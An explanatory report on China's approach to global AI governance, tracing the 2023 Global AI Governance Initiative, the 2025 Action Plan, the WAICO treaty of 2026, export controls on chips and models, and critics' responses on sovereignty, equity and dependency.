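# China's official case for its approach to global AI governance: the 2023 Initiative, the 2025 Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

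## How China's proposals came about, 2023 to 2026

Since October 2023 the Chinese government has set out how it thinks countries should govern artificial intelligence together. President Xi Jinping began with the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative), a statement of principles. In July 2025 China followed it with the Global AI Governance Action Plan (the 2025 Action Plan), a set of 13 recommendations, and proposed a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

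The Global South is a loose political name for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and China counts itself among them. The AI divide is the gap between countries that can build and use advanced AI and those that cannot. Capacity building is help, such as training, infrastructure and data, that lets a country develop, use and regulate AI for itself. Chinese officials use "sovereignty" in AI to mean that each state may choose its own technology and rules without outside interference.

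Of the six main texts, only the last is a treaty.

| Text | Date | Who issued it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | 18 October 2023 | Xi Jinping, for China | Statement of policy |
| UN resolution 78/311 on AI capacity building | 1 July 2024 | UN General Assembly, on China's proposal | Recommendation to states |
| AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All | 25 September 2024 | Foreign Minister Wang Yi, for China | Political pledge |
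| Global AI Governance Action Plan | 26 July 2025 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Statement of policy |
| White paper on global governance | 17 June 2026 | China's State Council Information Office | Statement of policy |
| Agreement establishing WAICO | 16 July 2026 (signing) | The signatory governments | Treaty |

### Two meanings of "China's model"

When people write about China's model of AI governance, they often mean China's domestic rules. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) lists them: laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and measures on algorithms, generative AI services and "deep synthesis" (roughly, AI-made or AI-altered media). These rules stress security, ethical review and "core socialist values", and apply to companies that do business in China.

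The phrase can also mean what China proposes for relations between states: who gets a say in international rules, what rich countries owe poor ones, and whether one government may cut another off from chips. The official case is mainly about these questions. Neither the 2023 Initiative nor the 2025 Action Plan calls on other countries to copy Chinese law or mentions socialist values. China asks AI suppliers to obey the laws of each country they sell to.

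China's domestic rules and its international proposals overlap in places. Ethical review, for example, is required in China and recommended in the Initiative. Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, goes much further, arguing in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) that Beijing wants the world's AI institutions to mirror the Communist Party's norms at home. He may be right, but the official texts alone can't establish Beijing's motives. Critics who cite China's censorship rules against its international proposals still have to show how the two are connected, as do admirers who cite its domestic regulation as proof that the proposals are sound.

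### What China was responding to

US export controls on chips are the most obvious grievance. On 7 October 2022 the US government began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi announced the Initiative. The Initiative opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" without naming a country. That passage is more likely aimed at the 2022 controls than at the tightening, because such a document takes more than a day to draft.

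By 2026 China's language was blunter. In the white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), the State Council Information Office accused "some countries" of starting "tech wars" and building "small yards with high walls". The second phrase plays on "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's description of its controls.

China also had reason to feel left out of writing the rules for AI, because it belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for AI in 2019, and the Global Partnership on AI developed alongside them. The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023.

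Britain, by contrast, invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, as the newsletter Geopolitechs notes, and China signed the summit's declaration. So the Initiative's complaint about "exclusive groups" fits the G7 and the OECD much better than the British summit.

Meanwhile, the Council of Europe, Europe's main human-rights organisation, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature on 5 September 2024. The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database lists signatories from well outside Europe, including Japan and Canada, and records the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. WAICO's agreement was therefore not the first international treaty on AI, and Georgia has signed both it and the convention.

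### The 2023 Initiative reaches the UN

The Belt and Road Forum brings together leaders of countries that take part in China's programme of building and financing railways, ports and other infrastructure abroad. Its third meeting took place in Beijing on 17 and 18 October 2023, and Xi announced the Initiative in his opening speech on the second day. The audience was friendly, since most Belt and Road countries are developing ones and many already had Chinese loans or telecoms equipment.

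On the same day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs grouped the new text with three of Xi's other proposals, the Global Development, Global Security and Global Civilization Initiatives, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In 2025 Xi added the Global Governance Initiative, which has a confusingly similar name to the AI text but concerns the international order as a whole.

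Five days after the speech, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General and asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The UN circulated it on 30 October as A/78/565.

The number can make the Initiative look weightier than it is. Zhang sent the text "for your reference" and attached it to five existing agenda items, none specifically about AI (one concerns the ban on biological weapons). Circulating a document doesn't require a vote. The Initiative is evidence of what China thinks, but it doesn't legally bind China or place any obligation on other governments.

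### The 2024 resolution and China's capacity-building plan

A General Assembly resolution carries more weight than a national proposal because other states have to accept it. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. China then introduced its own, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 as resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The Assembly recorded no vote, which usually means consensus. Wang Yi later put the number of co-sponsors at 143, roughly three-quarters of the UN's members.

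The General Assembly resolved to narrow the AI divide and encouraged countries, especially developed ones, to offer training, joint research and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". The resolution does not cover military AI. It uses the verbs "encourages" and "calls upon", which are normal for General Assembly resolutions, since on matters like this they are recommendations. The Assembly set up no fund. It asked the Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources", on the difficulties developing countries face.

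The resolution's wording is also milder than China's own. The 2023 Initiative has a paragraph on national sovereignty, but the word "sovereignty" doesn't appear in the resolution. Basu therefore goes further than the text supports in describing the resolution as linking AI to national sovereignty. The resolution also refers repeatedly to human rights, a phrase missing from the Initiative. It reads like a draft trimmed until nobody would object, so its 143 co-sponsors are good evidence that countries want help with AI but weak evidence that they share China's view of who should govern it.

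Governments have still read more into the UN resolution than it says. On 1 September 2025 the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional group that includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states, met in Tianjin. They declared that all countries have an "equal right" to develop and use AI, "in line with" the resolution, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. That wording is closer to the Initiative, which uses "equal rights", than to the resolution, in which the General Assembly wrote that states "should enjoy equal opportunities" while respecting intellectual property.

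China followed the resolution with its own plan. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, Wang (2024) announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a meeting that China and Zambia hosted in New York on 25 September 2024. He promised ten actions on infrastructure, use of AI in industry, training, data, and safety. Most were offers to cooperate, without stated funding, but he made one promise that anyone could check, which was to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Participants from nearly 40 countries had already attended a first workshop, held in Shanghai with the UN Secretariat.

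Wang also promised to help build open-source AI communities. Open-source AI often means open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

In the same speech he proposed a "group of friends", the UN's term for an informal caucus of states interested in a subject. China and Zambia chair the group, which Basu says includes eighty countries and UN entities. Basu also credits it with tabling the July resolution, which can't be right if Wang was still proposing the group in September.

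### 2025: from a UN institution to one in Shanghai

Up to this point China had asked for a new institution inside the UN. The Initiative backed discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international body to govern AI, and Wang repeated the idea in New York. UN members had just agreed on something smaller in the Global Digital Compact, their September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. It led to a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments on AI governance.

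China endorsed the two UN mechanisms at the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai. The conference published the Action Plan on 26 July. On the same day Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, proposed a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

The Action Plan's authorship is unclear. In the official English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the conference is the publisher, an unspecified "we" puts the plan forward, and the appeal is to "all parties". Ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries took part in the event, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), but the plan doesn't list any governments that endorsed it. China's later white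 paper counts the plan among China's own proposals, which is a sensible way to read it. The plan creates no legal duties.

Reports differ on how soon China's Action Plan followed the American one. The White House released America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three days before the Chinese plan. That is too little time to prepare a considered response, and the date of the Shanghai conference where China released its plan had been set well beforehand. The two plans did contrast, however. The American plan was about faster innovation, data centres at home and the spread of US technology. Basu finds little in it on diplomacy beyond the aim of countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

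Xi himself proposed WAICO on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. Fudan University describes this as the first time China's top leader formally proposed it at a multilateral summit. APEC's members include the United States and Japan, so the audience was tougher than the one at the Belt and Road Forum.

### 2026: the white paper and the treaty

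The white paper of 17 June 2026 is a broad statement on world order, with only a few paragraphs on AI. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) notes that it appeared just as the G7 was publishing its own prescriptions. The white paper lists AI among the "public goods" that China provides to the world, together with climate policy, public health and biodiversity. In the preface, China urged countries to uphold the UN-centred system "instead of reinventing the wheel", but a month later it hosted the signing of an agreement for an AI organisation independent of the UN.

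In May 2026, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed. No country had formally announced its membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) before the signing, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July, 29 countries signed the treaty, with Wang Yi signing for China and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attending. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that Xi opened that year's WAIC on 17 July, his first in-person appearance there.

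More governments signed over the following two weeks. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

A government that signs a treaty declares that it means to take part and should not undermine the treaty in the meantime. Its full obligations normally begin once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has come into force. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun presented China as the first country to do so. According to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), Guo said WAICO had 38 founding members and described it as still in preparation.

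China also led the creation of the International Organization for Mediation, a Hong Kong-based body that settles disputes between states, and this is a recent precedent for the pace. According to the white paper, 33 countries signed its founding convention on 30 May 2025, the convention entered into force on 29 August, and the organisation opened on 20 October. WAICO is moving more slowly. China announced the first ratification nearly four months after WAICO's own signing.

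## What the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan say

China published most of its case in two short documents, well before there was a WAICO treaty to sign. The 2023 Initiative lists principles mixed with grievances. The 2025 Action Plan is longer, more practical and much more polite.

### The 2023 Initiative

The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) has three introductory paragraphs and eleven proposals. Under the proposal on sovereignty, a country that supplies AI to another should "strictly abide by" the other's laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or meddle in another country's "internal affairs, social systems and social order".

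The requirement to obey local law is easy to understand. A Chinese or American company that sells a chatbot in Brazil should follow Brazilian law. The ban on interference is much harder to apply, because "social order" could cover almost anything. Most governments would welcome an end to foreign election meddling, but some would also use the clause against a foreign chatbot that gives truthful answers about their political prisoners. The Initiative has no test to distinguish these cases.

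China (2025) submitted the text to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in Chinese and English, and the two versions differ slightly. The Chinese version adds that suppliers should accept the jurisdiction of the other country's law. In it, China also opposes using "technological advantages" in AI for manipulation, which implies technologically strong states, while the English wording applies to anyone.

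China wants all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". In Chinese diplomacy, "social system" usually refers to whether a state is socialist or capitalist, so the phrase means, among other things, that a country shouldn't lose access to AI because a communist party governs it.

These look like rights not to be obstructed. China opposes "drawing ideological lines", forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, and disrupting the supply chain through monopolies and coercive measures. It doesn't propose requiring anyone to sell or give AI to others. The state-owned newspaper Global Times reported the Initiative alongside the latest US chip controls.

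Here too the Chinese text is narrower than the English. It includes the word "maliciously" (恶意) twice, so China opposes malicious obstruction of other countries' AI and malicious disruption of the supply chain. Nearly every state, including China, restricts some exports on security grounds. An American official could accept the Chinese sentence and reply that the US chip controls aren't malicious.

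In its English text, China calls on the world to share AI knowledge and make AI technologies public "under open-source terms", with no exception for dangerous models or trade secrets. The Chinese text uses the verb "encourage", which is more realistic, since no government makes its companies publish all their AI.

China's safety proposals call for tests based on risk levels, with management that varies by tier and category, so a medical system would presumably face more checks than a music recommender. China wants "agile governance", meaning rules that officials can change quickly as the technology changes. It also wants developers to make their systems easier to explain, monitor and trace, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* notes that the proposals resemble British and American ones for evaluating models, but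 adds that Beijing was also protecting its own access to AI and its sovereignty.

China does not define "human control", which could mean that a person approves every important decision or only that somebody can switch the system off. It also does not say who would run the tests, or what result should stop a developer from releasing a model.

China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible with military AI. China is itself a major country, so the request applies to its own army as much as to the American one, but it does not prohibit any weapons.

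Other proposals cover privacy, discrimination, ethical review and the use of AI against climate change. Most governments could sign these without much trouble. (China's list of humanity's "common values" even includes democracy and freedom, though without a definition of either.)

In the final proposal, China wants developing countries to have more "representation and voice", and it supports discussions at the UN on creating an institution to govern AI, but it doesn't describe the institution's powers. Elsewhere in the Initiative, it favours decisions by consensus. This would protect small countries from being outvoted, but it would also let China or the United States block any rule, so the resulting rules would probably be weak.

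### The 13 points of the 2025 Action Plan

Eight of the plan's 13 points are mainly about building or using AI. The opening lines are also enthusiastic, and in the official English they describe AI as "an international public good", something that benefits everyone. The newsletter Sinocism translates the Chinese more cautiously, writing that AI "can also serve as" one. The cautious version is better, because a country without reliable electricity doesn't yet get much of the benefit.

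**Growth and use (points 1 to 3).** The Action Plan calls on governments, companies and researchers to speed up innovation and spread AI through farming, factories, medicine, schools and other fields. It encourages "bold experimentation" and asks countries to explore uses for "AI Plus", which Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* describes as China's own campaign for spreading AI through its economy. AI Plus is the clearest case of a domestic Chinese policy appearing in the international text, and it is industrial policy rather than regulation.

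**Infrastructure, open source, data and energy (points 4 to 7).** Point 4 matters most to the Global South. In it, the Action Plan calls for faster construction of clean power, networks, computing power and data centres, and for a common system of standards for computing power. It also calls for support for countries to develop AI "in line with their national conditions", and for help for the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". The word "truly" suggests that access means more than being able to use a chatbot on a website, but the plan gives no measure of what would count.

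Point 5 of the Action Plan covers open-source communities and the sharing of technical documents, including documentation for APIs (the interfaces through which one program uses another). Unlike the Initiative, it limits the open flow of technology resources to those that are "non-sensitive". The Action Plan does not specify who decides what is sensitive, so presumably each government does, and a government that restricts chip exports could use the same word to justify its restrictions.

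Point 6 has a similar loophole. It calls for data to flow in a "lawful, orderly and free" way, but a country with strict laws on data exports could satisfy "lawful" while ignoring "free". It also proposes exploring a global platform for sharing data. Point 7 covers standards for energy and water efficiency, low-power chips, and AI's uses in climate policy.

**Standards and the public sector (points 8 and 9).** Point 8 backs three bodies that write technical standards: ISO (most industries), the IEC (electrical and electronic technology) and the ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency). Point 9 says public services such as hospitals and schools should adopt reliable AI early, assess its safety regularly, and respect patents and software copyright.

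Point 10 of the Action Plan, on safety, is more detailed than the Initiative's paragraph. It includes risk assessment, testing, emergency response, secure handling of training data, and research into interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs). The *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, also identifies safety measures in other points of the plan, such as technical safety guidelines for open-source communities.

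The most ambitious of these is in point 12, where the drafters propose platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments. Countries would accept each other's test results, which makes sense only if they agree on what to test and trust each other to report failures.

Just Security finds the Chinese plan's safety language vague compared with the American plan released the same week, which covers specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and assigns particular agencies to test for them. The American plan is more detailed, but it was written as instructions to the US government, while the Chinese plan is an appeal to the whole world and has no power to assign such tasks.

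**The UN, capacity building and participation (points 11 to 13).** Point 11 makes the UN the "main channel" for digital governance and supports the early launch of its scientific panel and dialogue on AI. Point 12 encourages "leading countries in AI" to help developing ones through infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and shared datasets. Point 13 aims to keep companies, think tanks and researchers in different countries talking to one another.

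### What changed between the two texts

| Subject | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Suppliers obey local law; no interference through AI | A general principle, alongside respect for "developmental differences" |
| Equal rights to AI | For all countries, whatever their social system | No equivalent clause |
| Barriers | Opposition to exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |
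| Human control | AI should "always" remain under it | "Controllability" only |
| Military AI | Prudence, especially from major countries | Absent |
| Computing power and data centres | Absent | Faster construction worldwide |
| Developing countries' "representation and voice" | Should increase | Phrase absent; an "inclusive and fair" system instead |
| United Nations | Discussions on a new AI institution | "Main channel"; support for two agreed mechanisms |

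The Action Plan is softer in tone than the Initiative. "Oppose" appears four times in the English Initiative and never in the Action Plan, where the only trace of the chip dispute is the mild request about barriers. The plan doesn't mention the United States, and neither text contains the word "hegemony". Just Security describes the plan as setting out a vision that opposes US hegemony, which is a fair account of Beijing's wider diplomacy but not of the plan's wording.

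China's grievances returned in the white paper of June 2026, in stronger language than the Initiative's, which suggests that China had not dropped them by 2025. The Action Plan was probably written to win applause from a conference full of foreign guests.

The omission of the phrase "human control" calls for the same caution. On the day the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang argued at the same conference that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI. So the Chinese government still held that position, whatever its reason for leaving the phrase out. The omission of the military clause is harder to judge, because a plan about development and public services has no obvious place for one. We can infer little from the omission about what China's armed forces intend.

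Tiered management of risk appears in both the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan, and again in a plan on AI ethics that China's industry ministry helped to produce, described in Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). It is fair to conclude from this repetition that Chinese officials have consistently favoured this way of regulating AI. An omission from one text would be weaker evidence that their priorities had changed. None of these texts contains information about how strictly anyone applies the tiers.

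Much of the 2025 Action Plan, including some of what looks new, compiles positions that China had reached during 2024. The World AI Conference had already backed the UN as "main channel" in its Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, which China included in the same UN submission. Point 4's phrase about truly accessing AI comes almost word for word from the capacity-building plan that Wang Yi announced in September 2024, which is also the source of the wording on a global data-sharing platform.

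The Action Plan repeats at least one earlier proposal in weaker form. In September 2024, China wanted global frameworks for assessing AI risk "under the framework of the U.N.", with attention to developing countries' interests. Point 10 of the plan calls only for a "widely recognized" safety framework, without specifying which body should host it.

The plan is warmer toward the UN in general than the Initiative but less demanding, and it doesn't call for a new institution. *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (Fu, 2025), from China's UN representative, presents the plan as further follow-up to the Global Digital Compact. The plan doesn't mention WAICO.

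Basu takes China's support for UN processes as a sign that China increasingly believes it can control the organisation. China may also favour the UN simply because it has a vote there and none at the G7. The words "main channel" fit both explanations, so they can't show which is right.

Both texts emphasize respect for national differences. The Initiative calls for "full respect for differences in policies and practices", and the Action Plan refers to national conditions and differences in development. The plan does not ask other countries to copy Chinese law, but its proposals for regulatory coordination, interoperable standards and mutual recognition of tests would all require governments to bring some of their rules closer together. Later negotiations would determine which governments change their rules, and by how much.

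### Following one country through both texts

A low-income country that wants its hospitals to use AI to read X-rays may have no suitable data centre and send nobody to the committees that write AI standards. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, lists poor infrastructure and weak participation in rule-making among the usual constraints on developing countries.

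The 2023 Initiative doesn't use the term "computing power" and gives this country little help in getting it. The country has an equal right to use AI and might download an open-weight model for free, but it would still need machines to run it. If a foreign government blocked a sale of chips, this country's diplomats could quote the Initiative in protest. The Initiative also says "efforts should be made" to assist developing countries, but doesn't specify who should make them.

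China does better on standards. It wants norms and standards based on broad consensus, "equal rules" for all, and a bigger voice for developing countries. These political commitments are vague, but they address the complaint that a few rich countries write the rules.

Two years later the position is nearly reversed. Point 4 of the Action Plan covers computing power and data centres, and point 12 refers to a group of potential donors, the "leading countries in AI", which surely includes both China and the United States. But the plan does no more than "encourage" these countries to act, and the forms of help range from joint infrastructure to "supply-demand matchmaking events", where companies selling AI meet potential buyers. A government hoping for a data centre could therefore be offered only products to buy.

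The Action Plan offers less help with standards than it appears to. The country almost certainly belongs to the ITU already, since nearly every state does. Point 8 gives it no extra vote, no reserved committee seat and no money to send engineers to meetings. The Action Plan also stresses industry's role in speeding up standards, which favours countries that have an AI industry. It omits the Initiative's promise of more "representation and voice", which would have been useful here.

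Neither text includes a funding amount, a deadline or a legal duty to help. China could have set at least a deadline, as it did for the workshops it promised in 2024. Concordia AI points out that the Action Plan names no government body to carry it out, so a government seeking help wouldn't know which one to contact.

China partly fixed that in July 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission, its economic planning agency, and other departments issued a follow-up plan covering eight areas from data to ethics, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). The Chinese text, which Yicai printed in full, plainly offers developing countries "inclusive" computing services (普惠, which suggests wide and affordable access, though not necessarily free). It also includes support for countries that want to adapt open-source models to local needs, and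 joint work on international standards. The plan still gives no amount, price or date.

The form of the computing service would matter as much as its price. Yao argues that good cooperation should go beyond selling equipment, granting access to a platform or running short courses, and should leave the country with its own infrastructure, trained people and ability to test systems for safety. With a cloud account on servers in China, the hospitals would get their X-rays read but would depend on a foreign supplier to keep the service running. A data centre at home would cost far more, take years to build and need local engineers to run it. The 2026 plan could cover either option, since it mentions both computing services and jointly built infrastructure.

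## How Chinese leaders appeal to developing countries, and how critics answer

Premier Li Qiang made China's case in person at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and Xi Jinping did so at the July 2026 conference. Such speeches are good evidence of whom a government wants to win over and how it wants them to see the issue, but not of whether their listeners were persuaded.

In his most quoted lines, Li said that "a few countries and a few enterprises" held the key resources, and that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would turn AI into an "exclusive game", according to a Bloomberg report in TechCentral, a South African news site. Taipei Times (2025) has "blockage" instead of "restrictions", which sounds more like a complaint about chips. Two English accounts in Chinese state media, CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025) and China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body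 on AI* (2025), focus on openness and cooperation. They omit this passage, and with it Li's main grievance, though perhaps only for reasons of length.

Li didn't name the United States. Xi named it only to credit it with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where young scholars first proposed the idea of AI. In the rest of his speech, which Xinhua published in English as *Full text* (2026), he was careful to criticise practices rather than countries.

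Neither man set out a formal argument, so the numbered steps below are reconstructions.

### Sovereignty

1. Countries have different civilisations and cultures.
2. AI carries values with it and can wear those differences away.
3. So each state should choose its own AI and its own rules for it.

Xi came close to stating the first two steps when he said AI should not "erode or undermine the diversity of world civilizations". The word "sovereignty" doesn't appear in the English text of his speech. The speech also doesn't include the third step, which appears in the 2023 Initiative and in a position paper on cyber governance that China presented at the UN the same week.

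The argument is weakest where it moves from cultures to states. Linguistic minorities and dissident novelists are part of a country's culture, but under step 3 only the government chooses.

Michael Caster runs the China programme at ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he argues that China's idea of sovereignty leaves digital governance "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law". He thinks that in practice this means deferring to state control of information. For example, if a government ordered chatbots not to discuss a massacre, foreign critics would be accused of interference.

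China's defenders can partly answer by pointing out that a state's claim to sovereignty doesn't cancel the human rights treaties it has ratified, and that the UN resolution China sponsored in 2024 refers to human rights repeatedly. Governments also have ordinary reasons to want their own rules, such as enforcing election law or protecting children. A country without its own rules would get the defaults of a company in California or Hangzhou. This is a decent defence of a state's right to choose its technology, but it doesn't help a citizen whose own government is the censor, and Xi didn't mention human rights in his speech.

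Basu warns that, wherever it runs, a language model from a Chinese company might censor material on topics such as the right to protest. A country that adopted the model would then be importing Chinese rules, which step 3 was meant to prevent, so this should worry even governments that like the sovereignty argument.

In DigiChina's *Forum*, Johanna Costigan, an editor at the Stanford project, uses Taiwan to test Beijing's calls for respect for other cultures. Taiwan is developing its own language model, partly to avoid depending on Chinese ones. The model uses Taiwanese government data, the languages of Taiwan's ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this work.

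Beijing would presumably answer that Taiwan isn't a state. That would be consistent, but it would mean the principle protects recognised governments, whereas Xi was talking about cultures. Costigan is making a prediction and reports no Chinese move against the model. Most developing countries recognise Beijing and not Taipei, so the example probably hurts China less in Indonesia than in the United States.

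### Equity

1. AI draws on knowledge that all of humanity built up.
2. What everyone helped to build should benefit everyone.
3. At present a few countries and companies hold most of it.
4. So leaving poor countries out would be unjust, and the countries that are ahead should help them.

Xi called AI "an invaluable asset that encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom" and warned against "creating new historical injustice". He didn't specify the earlier injustice, but he had begun with the steam engine and electricity, so he probably meant the industrial revolution, which made some countries rich while they colonised others. An audience from former colonies would understand the reference without an explanation.

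Few people dispute step 3. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, told the same conference that the UN was working to stop AI capabilities from staying concentrated in a few places, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World.

Step 2 is harder to defend. A medical textbook also rests on shared knowledge, but its publisher still charges for it. The argument is somewhat stronger for AI, because companies train language models directly on text written by people around the world, most of whom weren't paid for this use. That supports a claim to some share of the benefits, but justifying free data centres would take much more argument. Xi asked only that countries help with capacity building.

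Kendra Schaefer, who directs technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks the help could make recipients dependent on China. In the DigiChina forum she describes the popularity of Chinese open models as a chance to cultivate "global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning the chips, cloud services, models and applications that work together. According to India's World, this could happen as local developers learn Chinese tools and officials adopt the matching standards, making it expensive to switch after a few years.

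How much this matters depends on how a country gets its AI. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, points out in the CEIAS collection that users can also fine-tune an open-weight model (train it further for a particular purpose). A health ministry with the weights on its own computers can keep using them if the supplier goes bankrupt or its government falls out with the supplier's. It can also adapt the model to local languages, keep patients' records in the country, and pay a different company to host the model. A ministry that uses a closed model over the internet can do none of this without the supplier's agreement.

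Hardware limits this freedom. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released just before the 2026 conference, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). At one byte per parameter, holding the model in memory would take about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. Compression could halve that number, and smaller models need far fewer chips, but many poor countries would still have to rent the largest models from cloud providers.

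Having the weights of one model also doesn't entitle anyone to the next one. Schaefer notes that rising training costs make closed models more tempting for Chinese companies, and García Herrero notes that nobody can charge much for a model that anyone may copy. Users of downloaded models may therefore have more reason to fear that the free releases will stop than that China will trap them into depending on it. Schaefer's warning applies much better to cloud services.

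Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, says studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than comparable Western ones. A hospital that runs its own copy of such a model has to deal with this weakness itself.

### Opposition to technological dominance

1. Countries need advanced AI, and the chips behind it, to develop.
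2. Some governments withhold them in the name of national security.
3. One country's security doesn't outrank everyone else's.
4. So no country should use export controls, or a stretched idea of security, to hold others back.

Xi asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". A year earlier, Li had called the short supply of chips and computing power a bottleneck.

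The obvious target is the US system of chip controls, which has changed a good deal since 2022. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed part of it. US officials had presumed they would refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China, but began to judge them case by case.

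Other parts became tighter. On 31 May the bureau confirmed that the licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to the law-firm note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia, for example. India's World reports that in June the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

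Washington answers that its chip controls serve a military purpose. When it tightened them in 2023, the bureau said it wanted to restrict China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage", according to the trade-law summary *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The same chip can train a model for reading X-rays or one for picking military targets, and the seller usually can't tell how it is used after delivery. This is a serious objection to step 4, because no government, including China's, thinks it has a duty to equip a rival's army.

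Chinese officials can reply that the controls also hit companies that have nothing to do with weapons, and that Washington wants more than security. American officials have made that reply easier to defend. Basu reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said in New Delhi in 2026, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." The Taipei Times listed the erosion of US technological dominance among Washington's worries, alongside military concerns.

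It is less clear that developing countries share this grievance. The chip rules described here are aimed mainly at Chinese companies. The people interviewed around the conference for Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* complained most about export controls and US blacklists, and the goodwill gesture they most often wanted was for Washington to take Chinese companies off those lists. A Kenyan official, for example, has little stake in whether that happens. The June restriction on Anthropic's models is a better example for China to use because it applied to foreigners in general.

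### China's own export controls

China may now have to defend controls of its own. On 8 July, nine days before Xi's speech, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had held talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, says the talks covered whether foreigners should be able to download the weights of Chinese models.

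After these reports, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft on 16 October that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. They took comments until 15 November, but told companies to start registering such exports at once. The thresholds for large models are more than 10^26 operations of training computation, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) attributes these figures to a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data".

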